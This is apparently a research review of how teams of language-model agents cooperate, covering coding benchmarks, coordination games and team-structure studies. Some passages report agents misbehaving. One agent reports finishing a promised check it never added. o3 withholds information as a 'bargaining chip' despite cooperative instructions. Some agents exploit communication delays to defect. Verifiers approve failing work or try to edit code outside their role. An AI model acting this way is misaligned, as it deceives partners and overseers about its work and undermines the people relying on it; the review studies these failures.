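The models responded to their partners' payments, though not in the most profitable way. Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five scripted partners that always paid 0, always paid 2 or always paid 4. For every model but Grok, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in payments, while risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5 per cent. With partners that always paid 4, the group was certain to reach the target and the best response was to pay nothing, yet every model paid something. An agent might reasonably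 pay at first while it learns what its partners do, but Qwen3-235B and Grok kept paying after the pool was full, adding an average of 8.1 and 16.2 units respectively. The prompt did not show the running total, so faulty addition could explain some of this waste.

Agents that always contribute an equal share do well with copies of themselves, but the group misses its target if even one other agent contributes less. Five Gemini agents and one Qwen3-235B agent reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. If the Gemini agents contribute 20 units each and the Qwen agent stops at 18, the pool holds 118, which is 2 short of the target, and everyone may lose their savings. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok agents tended to contribute more than their share, so they could make up for the Qwen agent's shortfall.

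Within a group, the agent that contributes least keeps the most, even if it causes the group to fail. In a simulated population of six agents that copied higher earners, selection therefore favoured Qwen3-235B. At a risk of 90 per cent, the mixture of models it favoured reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for models chosen at random. In a population of 30, where agents met in randomly drawn groups, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, because agents that caused their own groups to fail had to compete with agents from groups that had succeeded.

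## Messages, promises and expectations in joint work

Two agents working on one task for the same user often do worse than a single agent would, even though they gain nothing by letting each other down. By contrast, an agent that over-fishes or free-rides can benefit from doing so, at least for a while.

### Two features, one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source code libraries. In each task, the agents receive identical copies of a program, and each adds a different feature. For example, one agent changes how a library saves images while the other adds backups to the same saving step. Each agent sees only its own assignment and its own copy. It can take up to 100 actions and can message its partner in ordinary English at any time.

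When both agents finish, software merges their patches, the changes each made to the code. If both agents changed the same lines, the merge may produce a conflict. A small language model resolves trivial conflicts, such as differences in indentation, but any other conflict counts as a failure. The merged program must then pass the tests for both features.

Khatua and colleagues made sure that the features in each set were compatible by writing one program that contained them all and passed every test. The features still overlap, and the researchers' own solutions to the two features conflicted in 77.3 per cent of tasks.

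Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25 per cent of tasks. A single agent adding both features succeeded about twice as often, a coordination gap of roughly 25 percentage points. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. The researchers suggest that easy tasks leave agents with effort to spare for coordination, and on the hardest tasks a single agent tends to fail too.

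On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. The two-agent score is far above 25 per cent, so these tasks were unusually easy. Part of the decline may simply reflect the number of features that had to work. If each extra agent added a feature, and each feature worked independently with the same probability *q*, a group of *n* agents would succeed with probability *qⁿ*. The two-agent score implies that *q* is about 0.83, which predicts 57 per cent for three agents and 47 per cent for four. The measured scores are lower, which suggests that the additional agents also interfered with one another.

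### Agreeing where to edit but not what to write

The agents spent up to 20 per cent of their actions on messages, divided about equally between plans, questions and updates. Removing the messaging tool did not significantly change success rates, but four of the five models produced significantly fewer merge conflicts when they could send messages.

Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of agreement. Agents can avoid a merge conflict by agreeing where each will edit, but to pass the tests they must also agree what the code will do. For example, if two agents edit different lines, their patches merge cleanly, but the program still fails if one agent's code reports a time in seconds and the other's expects milliseconds. In one failed run, two agents carefully divided up the lines but never discussed which values their code should use.

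When an agent sent a plan in its first message, 29.4 per cent of runs ended in a conflict, compared with 51.5 per cent otherwise. Pairs that avoided conflicts sent 2.04 plans for every question and mentioned 32.6 line numbers per run, compared with 1.31 and 22.5 for pairs that had conflicts. These are correlations, and agents may ask more questions because they are already in trouble. The messages met the criterion for positive listening described earlier, since they changed what the receivers did, but they didn't settle the decisions that the tests depended on.

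### Ignored plans, broken promises and unanswered questions

The researchers read 50 runs in which pairs failed and assigned each a main cause. In 42 per cent, the cause was a wrong expectation: one agent had explained what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if that work did not exist. In one run, agent A said it would call a function that agent B was writing, and B said where its code would go. A then wrote its part as though B's code would not be there.

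The Stanford HAI article *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes a similar exchange. One agent warned its partner that adding a certain heading together with the first agent's code would cause a merge conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including both, and did so.

Broken commitments caused 32 per cent of the failures. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 that would run before anything else, and later reported that it had finished. The merged program did not contain the check. Its partner had relied on the promise and could not verify it, because it had no access to the other agent's copy.

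The remaining 26 per cent were communication failures. In one case, an agent asked which of several approaches its partner preferred and got no answer. Both agents kept working under assumptions that might not match.

These percentages represent 21, 16 and 13 of only 50 runs, too few to establish which cause is most common. The researchers also read only failed runs, so they cannot say how often successful pairs break promises too. Some of the transcript studies described earlier share this weakness. Khatua and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training contributes to the wrong expectations. Developers teach models to be wary of claims they cannot check, but an agent in a separate workspace has to rely on such claims.

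Only a few pairs worked well together without being told how. Some divided the roles and had both agents confirm the division. Others gave each agent an exact range of lines. In the best negotiations, one agent set out two complete plans and the other picked one, so a single reply settled what both would do. Improving the prompts raised success only slightly.

### Solo skill that does not carry over

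Joint programming is complicated, and a failure may have several causes. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) used a much simpler task. Two agents had to find a route through a maze of 36 cells. Each received a map with about half of the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents could talk however they liked, but they had to agree on every move.

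The score is the share of the route they completed,

score = (*a* − *b*) / *a*,

where *a* is the length of the shortest route and *b* is the distance left at the end. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models. Half solved the mazes almost perfectly when a single agent had the full map. The researchers also gave a single agent both partial maps, to separate the difficulty of combining information from that of working with a partner. Nearly every model did worse with a copy of itself than alone. Small models trained to imitate larger ones seemed to drop the most in performance.

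One pair of Grok 3 agents failed because the first agent gave coordinates as row then column, while the second gave them as column then row. The start at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5) look the same either way, so neither agent noticed the mismatch. When the second agent reported a wall at (1, 2), the first accepted this, although its own map showed that cell as open.

Scores also depended on which agent spoke first, as these results for three OpenAI models show.

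| Agent that starts | With o3 | With GPT-4.1 | With GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| **GPT-4.1 mini** | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

When o3 went first, it set out a numbering scheme, described its whole map and asked about particular cells. When GPT-4.1 mini went first, it just proposed a first step, and o3 partly copied its vague style and planned only one move at a time.

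The researchers used this to help weaker models. They had o3 write the opening message, then replaced o3 with a second copy of the weaker model. The message raised the score substantially, although o3 had seen only half the map and could not have supplied the route. Bringing in o3 later helped less, especially after a long exchange between the weaker models. The maze results make it unlikely that the gap in CooperBench comes only from the difficulty of merging code.

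### Newer models and shared code

Later tests on CooperBench show that the gap depends heavily on whether agents can see each other's work. CooperBench's *team harness ablation report* compares several arrangements of GPT-5.5 agents on the same 50 tasks, and CooperBench (2026) runs some of these arrangements on the full set of tasks. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 tasks. In the rows marked "shared repository", agents could fetch each other's changes while they worked.

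| Agents | Number of tasks | One agent | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, messages only | 50 | 48% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5, shared repository | 50 | 48% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5, shared repository | about 650 | 56% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, one feature each | 47 | 55% | 28% |

Like pairs of GPT-5 agents before them, pairs of GPT-5.5 agents did about half as well as a single agent when they could only exchange messages. Giving them a shared repository more than doubled their success on the same tasks. This supports the view that agents struggle because they can't check what a partner has done.

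It is less clear whether pairs with a shared repository do better or worse than one agent. They did better on the 50 tasks but slightly worse on the full set. In another comparison on 50 tasks, a single GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 27 times and a pair 25 times, so a difference of a few tasks means little and the full set is the better guide. Teams in which a lead agent combined both patches succeeded in 61 to 62 per cent of tasks, more than single agents or these pairs.

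Sharing code also created a new problem. The two agents handed in identical patches in 32 per cent of tasks, which CooperBench attributes to agents copying each other until one feature replaced the other. This cannot explain every identical patch, because pairs passed about half of all tasks and only 13 per cent of patches differed and merged cleanly. Some of the identical patches probably contained both features.

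Du and colleagues also found 183 tasks whose hidden tests required something the instructions had left out or contradicted. In one case, the instructions called a setting "compress" while the tests called it "compression". Without these tasks, a single GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 66.3 per cent of the time and a pair with a shared repository succeeded 59.1 per cent of the time. Removing the tasks widened the gap from 5 to 7 percentage points, so faulty tasks do not explain it.

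### Promises that software can check

If agents fail because they cannot verify each other's promises, making the promises verifiable should help. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) tested this with GPT-5.5 agents that worked one after the other, with the second starting from the first's finished code. When the two agents' features were closely connected, the most common failure specific to teamwork was that the second agent broke the first agent's feature while adding its own.

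The researchers therefore had the first agent write a small test of its feature, which the second agent had to run and keep passing. Success rose from 5 of 14 tasks to 8, and the first feature now survived in all three additional successes. On another 14 tasks, where the second agent had not been breaking anything, success went from 9 to 8.

The researchers ran each condition only once, and such small results can mislead. In the same project, a different change led to success on 6 of 10 tasks, but on only 8 of 20 in a larger test. The pattern of the three recoveries is better evidence than their number, because they occurred exactly where the test should have helped.

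Working in sequence seems to have mattered at least as much. Agents working at the same time succeeded in 2 of the first 14 tasks, or 3 with similar tests, while a single agent succeeded in 5. Across 28 tasks, there were 7 cases in which parallel work broke a feature that a single agent had got right, and none in which sequential work did. Sequential agents don't have to predict a partner's code because it already exists, but they give up the time that parallel work could save.

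Du and colleagues built Relic, a system that turns agreements between agents into rules that software enforces. When agents keep running into the same problem, they can propose a rule, such as requiring fresh test results before anyone merges a change to shared code. Once the group adopts the rule, the software assigns responsibility for it and can block work that breaks it.

To test whether enforcement matters, the researchers gave rules from earlier projects to new teams of GPT-5.6 Terra agents. Teams without the rules passed 25.4 per cent of test cases, teams that could read the rules passed 34.6 per cent, and teams whose software also enforced them passed 41.2 per cent. The size of the benefit from enforcement is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.7 to 15.6 percentage points.

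On CooperBench, pairs of Claude Opus 4.6 agents using Relic succeeded in 371 of the 469 tasks that remained after the audit, or 79.1 per cent. This is well above the scores for GPT-5.5, but the comparison mixes different models, and the audit favoured Relic because it removed more of Relic's failures. Relic had passed only 21 of the 183 excluded tasks, partly because 39 of them had no official result, while each of the three GPT-5.5 arrangements had passed between 51 and 54. The test on 47 tasks is fairer because every arrangement used Claude Opus 4.6. Relic pairs succeeded in 28 tasks, a single agent in 26 and ordinary pairs in 13, so Relic closed the gap between pairs and a single agent but gave no clear advantage over working alone.

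### Swarms that build a game

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes much larger groups, of 10 to 80 agents, that had 12 hours to create a text-based fantasy game playable on the web. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Agents proposed changes to the main version of the code by opening pull requests.

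Anthropic tracked the share of pull requests that agents merged and how far they worked on the same files. If *p* is the share of a file that an agent wrote itself, the agent's code sharing across all its files is

code sharing = Σ *p*(1 − *p*) / Σ *p*.

An agent that wrote all of one file and half of another scores (0 + 0.25) / 1.5, or about 0.17, while one that wrote a tenth of every file it touched scores 0.9.

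Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and merged few. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents using Claude Sonnet 5 both merged most of their changes and shared code with other agents, though their level of sharing was high only compared with the other models.

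Keeping to separate files is a reasonable way to avoid conflicts, much like agreeing on exact line ranges, as successful pairs did in CooperBench. It becomes a weakness when a feature requires changes to several agents' files. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and speeds that didn't suit people, so the experiment does not show whether Sonnet 5's approach produced better software. Instructions that assigned roles or put one agent in charge made little difference. Anthropic reports no solo baseline for the game, so the merge rates show that newer models avoid or resolve conflicts better, but not that a swarm outperforms one agent.

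### Withholding help that costs nothing

An agent in CooperBench might ignore its partner's question because answering would use up one of its 100 actions. The experiment in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed that reason. Ten agents had 20 rounds to complete tasks, each of which required four pieces of information. The agents started with different pieces, and a public directory showed who held what. They could request and send pieces without limit or penalty, and they kept a copy of whatever they sent. Every agent had instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

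The best strategy is to request everything needed, answer every request and submit finished tasks immediately. Each agent has two tasks at a time and needs two rounds to complete them, so the group can finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program that followed this strategy averaged 204 tasks.

OpenAI's o3 completed 17 per cent as many tasks as the program, while the smaller o3-mini completed 50 per cent. To separate unwillingness from inability, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When requests were automatic, the agents only had to answer them and submit their tasks, and when answers were automatic, they only had to ask for the right pieces and submit. The table gives results as a percentage of the program's score.

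| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered requests well but was poor at asking for information and submitting tasks. o3 did very well once it no longer had to answer other agents. Its written reasoning suggests that it was unwilling to answer them, since 39.3 per cent of its private notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage. In one, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote no such notes. o3 seems to have treated the exchange as a market, although it had nothing to gain from doing so.

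The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. It answered 94.6 per cent of requests in normal play, which an unwilling agent would not have done, but it did much worse when the requests were automatic. The large number of automatic requests may have confused it, so a low score in that condition does not always show a refusal to help.

A payment of a tenth of a task's revenue for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the program's score. Spelling out the best strategy raised o3's output by 83 per cent and doubled GPT-5 mini's. Hiding other agents' earnings, public messages and the agents' own earlier notes helped some models but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15 per cent. Yadav and colleagues found no correlation between the models' general ability and their scores, so their results do not show that more capable models help less, though with only eight models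 they could easily have missed a correlation.

### Groups that correct too much

Agents that are all trying to help can still fail if each one does too much. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) studied this with a version of the guessing game that Riedl used, in which the players' numbers must add up to a hidden target. They compared four models with people who had played the same games in groups of 2 to 17. Players could not talk. In half of the games, they learned how far off the total was, and in the other half only whether it was too high or too low.

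Suppose three players learn that their total is 20 too high. If each lowers its number by 20, the total ends up 40 too low. The players have to predict how much of the correction the others will make. If a group with an error of *e* changes its total by *s* × *e*, the next error is

new error = (1 + *s*) × *e*.

An *s* of −1 removes the error at once. People averaged −0.767, which would turn an error of 20 into one of about 5 in the same direction. The models averaged −1.386, which would turn it into an error of about 8 in the opposite direction, so everyone would have to reverse course.

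When players knew the size of the error, groups of two or three people reached the target in an average of 4.3 rounds, compared with 5.0 to 11.3 for groups that used a single model. When players knew only the direction of the error, the models were slightly faster than people in groups of this size, taking 6.7 to 9.0 rounds compared with 9.3. The human advantage therefore came from making good use of the more detailed feedback.

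In the largest groups, 19 per cent of human players kept the same number throughout a game, which left fewer players to coordinate. No model did this. People also got faster from one game to the next, while most models did not improve.

Maini and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model to keep its number more often. Groups did best with versions that kept their number some of the time. The group overshoots if every agent changes its number, and the error remains if none does. The models in the main comparison were released in 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be steadier.

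### Partners that respond late

An agent's expectations of its partner also depend on how quickly it learns what the partner has done. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) tested this in a prisoner's dilemma, where the agents' interests again conflict. Two agents could switch between cooperation and defection every second for a minute, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3 and 1. Each change took effect and became visible to the partner after a delay of 0 to 20 seconds.

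Delay makes defection more profitable. An agent that exploits a cooperator earns 5 points a second instead of 3 until the partner's response takes effect, so a 5-second delay gains it about 10 points. Some agents exploited delays even though their instructions said nothing about doing so. One concluded from the lack of retaliation that its partner was patient, and defected.

For both GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, the rate of mutual cooperation was highest with no delay, fell sharply at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the recovery to the agents' tendency to retaliate and then quickly return to cooperation. One defection set off a chain of exploitation and counter-exploitation at moderate delays, but such chains were rarer at long delays because retaliation came so late. A simple simulation, in which agents mostly copied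 their partner but defected more often as the delay grew, produced a similar pattern.

The recovery may also depend on the experiment's design. Agents could see only the last 15 seconds of history, so with a 20-second delay, an agent's own defection was no longer visible by the time its partner retaliated. A one-minute game is also too short for a long chain of 20-second responses. The researchers ran ten games for each delay. They gave every agent the same personality, agreeable but anxious and careless, which probably made a quick return to cooperation more likely. Longer games in which agents can see more history would show whether cooperation still recovers when partners respond very late.

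## How team size and structure change performance

Most of the programming teams in the previous section were pairs of equals. Developers can also add more agents, put one in charge, or have them work separately until the end. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared these choices across 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark. The six benchmarks cover web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. The study used 2025 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

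### Five structures

Every structure used the same instructions and tools. Most teams had three agents doing the work.

- Single: one agent does the whole task.
- Independent: three agents attempt the task without talking, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- Centralized: an orchestrator assigns work to three agents and combines their results. The three do not talk to one another.
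- Decentralized: three agents work and debate in rounds until they settle on an answer.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also send each other a limited number of messages.

Independent teams show what parallel work achieves without communication. The other three add an orchestrator, discussion, or both.

### Overhead and efficiency

Kim and colleagues count turns, each of which is one round of reasoning and response. Overhead is the extra turns a team takes, and efficiency is success relative to turns:

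overhead = (team's turns − single agent's turns) / single agent's turns

efficiency = success rate / (team's turns / single agent's turns)

| Structure | Success rate | Turns | Overhead | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.466 | 7.2 | 0% | 0.466 |
| Independent | 0.370 | 11.4 | 58% | 0.234 |
| Decentralized | 0.477 | 26.1 | 263% | 0.132 |
| Centralized | 0.463 | 27.7 | 285% | 0.120 |
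| Hybrid | 0.452 | 44.3 | 515% | 0.074 |

An independent team takes 11.4 / 7.2 = 1.58 times as many turns as a single agent, so its efficiency is 0.370 / 1.58, or about 0.23. A hybrid team takes 6.15 times as many, so its efficiency is 0.452 / 6.15, or about 0.07. The single agent's success rate of 0.466 is its average over only four of the benchmarks, and its average over all six is about 0.455.

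The efficiency measure heavily penalizes teams for taking extra turns. A team that solved every task would score 1 divided by its relative turn count, so a team that takes more than 2.15 times as many turns as the single agent must score below the single agent's 0.466. Three of the four team structures exceeded that limit and could not have matched the single agent even by solving every task. The measure also ignores time, although agents working in parallel can take many turns at once.

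Turns grow faster than the number of agents, *n*. The fitted formula is

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)<sup>1.724</sup>,

which gives about 24 turns for three agents and 69 for six. But the formula rests on averages for each structure, and structure matters a great deal: with three agents each, independent teams took 11.4 turns and decentralized teams 26.1. Kim and colleagues conclude that beyond three or four agents, each has too little of a fixed budget left to reason well. Their own test of team size does not fit such a firm limit. When they varied the number of agents from one to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

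Every structure was supposed to get the same total budget, but the budgets matched only roughly. According to the appendix, a single agent could take at most 10 steps, while a decentralized team could take 27 (three agents, three rounds, three steps each). Having fewer steps therefore cannot explain why teams lost, but having more may explain some of their gains.

### Dividing a financial question and a crafting task

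The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. The table shows the share of tasks completed by a single agent and by the best and worst of the four kinds of team.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 32% | 35% (decentralized) | 21% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralized) |
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralized) | 55% (independent) |
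| Software repair | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| Minecraft planning | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |
| Office work | 63% | 66% (decentralized) | 56% (independent) |

The paper's headline figures are changes relative to a single agent's performance. Centralized teams did 80.8 per cent better in financial analysis, and independent teams did 70.0 per cent worse in planning. The average change across all benchmarks and structures was −0.3 per cent.

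A question about a company merger shows why teams helped in finance. The single agent searched the news, looked briefly at the company's filings, and then followed one lead after another for the rest of its seven turns. In the centralized team, one agent took news and regulation, another took the filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. None had to wait for another's result, and the orchestrator then combined their findings.

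In the planning benchmark, one task was to make a diorite wall. The single agent took three turns to look up the recipe, move six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and craft the wall. A centralized team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent was needed. The messages between the agents used effort that a single agent could spend on the task.

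This example comes from a centralized team, which did 50.3 per cent worse than a single agent. The 70.0 per cent drop occurred in independent teams, whose agents exchanged no messages, so messaging overhead cannot explain it. A more likely cause is that three separate attempts at a sequence of moves do not produce one good sequence when nobody compares them.

In finance, independent teams raised success from 35 to about 55 per cent without any communication between agents. That is roughly 20 of the 28 percentage points that centralized teams gained, so most of the benefit seems to come from searching more widely, and the rest from the orchestrator's coordination.

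### The 45 per cent threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to all 260 results and derived a rule from it: teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. Two of the equation's terms matter here. Together they make the effect of adding agents proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × (single agent's success),

where success is measured in standard deviations from the average. This reaches zero at 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which the paper converts to a success rate of about 45 per cent. The reasoning behind the rule is plausible, since a task that one agent usually completes leaves little for others to improve, while every extra message still costs something.

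The benchmarks mostly follow the rule. The best team beat the single agent on all three benchmarks below the threshold and did worse on two of the three above it. The exception is office work, where decentralized teams did slightly better than a single agent that already succeeded 63 per cent of the time.

The threshold is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the other number is right, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

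The evidence for the second term is also weaker than the paper suggests. The term's *p*-value was 0.004 at first, but rose to 0.084 after a correction for testing many terms and to 0.105 in an analysis that allows for similarities between results from the same benchmark. The paper still calls the threshold its most robust finding and cites values of 0.018 and 0.004 from the same two checks. Those values belong to a different term, which shows that success tends to be higher on tasks where single agents do well but doesn't show whether teams help.

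Chance could also produce part of the pattern. The paper reports that the rule held for 94 per cent of 16 pairings of a model with a benchmark in software repair and command-line work. The scores match that figure when the single agent is compared with the best of the four teams. But each score comes from only 20 tasks and could easily be off by 20 percentage points. The best of four such scores will often beat a single one, especially if the single score is low by bad luck.

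### How well the equation predicts

Cross-validated *R*² measures the share of the variation that an equation explains in results it was not fitted to. The full equation reached 0.373, while an equation with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. Adding overhead, efficiency and the other measures of coordination raised *R*² by 0.013, much less than the variation of 0.170 between different splits of the data.

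One reason may be that each measure has a single value per structure, used for every benchmark. All hybrid teams, for example, are assigned 515 per cent overhead, whatever their task. The equation can therefore hardly separate the effect of overhead from the effect of anything else that distinguishes hybrid teams.

The paper also reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams only 4.4 times, because an orchestrator can catch mistakes. These figures are estimates, drawn from records of the agents' work, of the extra effort that coordination failures cause. That is a strange measure for independent teams, because their agents do not coordinate. The figures cannot be ratios of failure rates, because a single agent failed 53.4 per cent of the time, so even a team that always failed would fail only 1.9 times as often. The success rates above imply that independent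 teams failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent, and centralized teams 1.01 times as often.

Error amplification has no significant effect on success once the equation includes the other factors (*p* = 0.658), and neither does its interaction with the number of tools (*p* = 0.332). Its interaction with the single agent's success has a *p*-value of 0.022, but is not significant after correction for multiple tests. The evidence that orchestrators help by containing errors is therefore weak.

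The equation does better at ranking structures. It identified the best one in 87 per cent of held-out cases, compared with 20 per cent for random guesses and 54 per cent for predictions from the model's ability alone. But the held-out cases came from the same six benchmarks, so the equation had already been fitted to other results from each of them. Kim and colleagues also tested it on web research with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It wrongly predicted that hybrid teams would do best with all three. Hybrid teams scored 39 to 44 per cent, while the best centralized or decentralized team scored 48 to 50 per cent. A developer with a new model or a new kind of task would still have to test several structures.

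### Verifiers that approve failing work

A checker can only stop errors that it recognises. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study with the same first author, tested checkers in teams where the operating system restricted each agent to its role. The planner read the full requirements but could not touch the files. The executor edited files and ran commands but saw only a short brief. The verifier read the requirements and the executor's results, then approved or rejected the work. A script graded the final product.

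When verifiers gave a verdict on failing work, they approved it 49.4 per cent of the time. The rate was 36 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini, 60 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 77 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Counting cases without a verdict as not approved lowers the overall rate to 22.3 per cent. Verifiers rejected less than 19 per cent of good work.

Suppose 20 of 100 submissions are correct. A verifier that rejects 19 per cent of correct submissions and approves 49.4 per cent of faulty ones will approve about 16 correct submissions and 40 faulty ones. Its approval raises the chance that a submission is correct only from 20 to 29 per cent.

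Some verifiers approved work without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that it had finished. In a test on 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points, while removing the planner lowered it by 2.4. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient of the three verifiers, so a stricter model might have helped. *Global Coherence* (2026), which reanalyses TeamBench runs by six models on 28 tasks, reports that removing the verifier lowered the share of tasks passed by 11 to 12 points. Whether a verifier helps evidently depends on the model, the tasks and the measure of success.

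People were also lenient in a small trial with the same roles. All 11 human teams approved their own work, but none of it passed the grading script. The script may have been too strict, because the researchers could not fully recreate the testing environment, and half of the submissions passed at least 83 per cent of its checks.

Instructions alone did not keep agents in their roles. When only instructions separated the roles, verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times, compared with 72 times under enforced limits. The pass rate was nearly the same, at 42.7 per cent with instructions alone and 40.5 per cent with enforced limits. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would not notice that many verifiers had stopped acting as independent checks.

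On average, full teams scored only 0.5 points more than a single agent with access to everything, which could be due to chance. Teams gained 15.7 points on the fifth of tasks where the single agent scored lowest and 8.8 on the next fifth, but lost 7 to 10 points on each of the remaining three fifths. This pattern fits the idea behind the 45 per cent rule, but how much independent support it adds is unclear, because the same single-agent scores were used both to sort the tasks and as the comparison. If the agent had an unlucky run on a task, that task would land in the lowest group, and almost any second attempt would improve on that score. Sorting tasks by one set of solo runs and comparing teams with another would show how much of the pattern remains.

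### Teams against repeated attempts

A team makes several attempts at parts of a problem, so it should also be compared with one agent that tries several times. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) audited nine studies and found that teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single agents with repeated attempts or a similar budget. The nine include the study with 260 combinations, whose budgets were only approximately matched, according to the audit.

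One of the nine, by Choi and colleagues (2025), shows how the choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. Five agents that debated were right 71.5 per cent of the time. That was better than a single answer, which was right 67.0 per cent of the time, but worse than a majority vote among five answers given without debate, which was right 74.7 per cent of the time.

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a similar result for simulated household tasks. With the same number of calls to the model, a team of planner, executor and critic succeeded 1.5 percentage points more often than a single agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.80). A team with two to three times as much computation only matched the single agent, with both succeeding 73.9 per cent of the time.

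Agents that have all read the same material cannot give each other new facts by debating. A team is easier to justify when its members hold different information, or when each can try something and report what happened.

### One large team or several small ones

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the second situation in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. Agents running on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, had 12 hours for each of 12 tasks, such as writing formal proofs or speeding up programs. Software scored every attempt, so only the best result mattered. Team members shared a forum and had no roles or manager.

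With 100 agents, a developer could run 100 separate attempts, one team of 100, or something in between. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of *N* attempts is

mean + standard deviation × *a*(*N*),

where *a*(1) = 0, *a*(10) = 1.54 and *a*(100) = 2.51. More attempts give more chances of an unusually good result, but each addition helps less than the one before.

In a task about classifying the points of a network, a single agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 agents should score 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7. A team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1. The predicted advantage for the teams is 13 per cent, and the measured advantage was 17 per cent. One team of 100 makes only a single attempt, so it can't benefit from variation between attempts, and only a higher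 average can improve its expected score.

Teams of 100 agents scored lower than teams of 64 on all four tasks that the researchers used to test large teams, and ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent. In the network task, two teams of 50 did better still. The evidence about the largest teams is thin, since the researchers ran each size only one to five times. The forum may have lowered these teams' scores, because in teams of 64 and 100 its index listed only the newest and unread posts.

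Working together helped small teams. A team of ten averaged 79.0 in the network task, compared with 69.1 for the best of ten separate agents, and teams did better in eight of the 12 tasks. Agents reported what they had tried on a forum and built on one another's best solutions. When an orchestrator replaced the forum, teams did worse than both forum teams and separate agents on all three tasks shown. Workers had to wait for the orchestrator and could learn of a discovery only through it.

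A difference in tasks may explain why this seems to contradict the success of orchestrators in financial analysis. An orchestrator can name the parts of a question about a merger in advance, but in an open-ended search for a faster program, nobody knows beforehand which agent will find something the others need.

Wang and colleagues also offer cleaner evidence that teams help less when one agent is already strong. With a better model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, separate agents soon reached the top score on easy tasks, so teams could add little, but teams still helped clearly on hard ones. The benefit of a team here depends on how much room for improvement remains after several solo attempts, which can't be expressed as a fixed percentage.

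Anthropic compared a team of 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview with agents working separately in a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The separate agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. The team used about 100,000 tokens per flaw, compared with about 310,000 for the separate agents.

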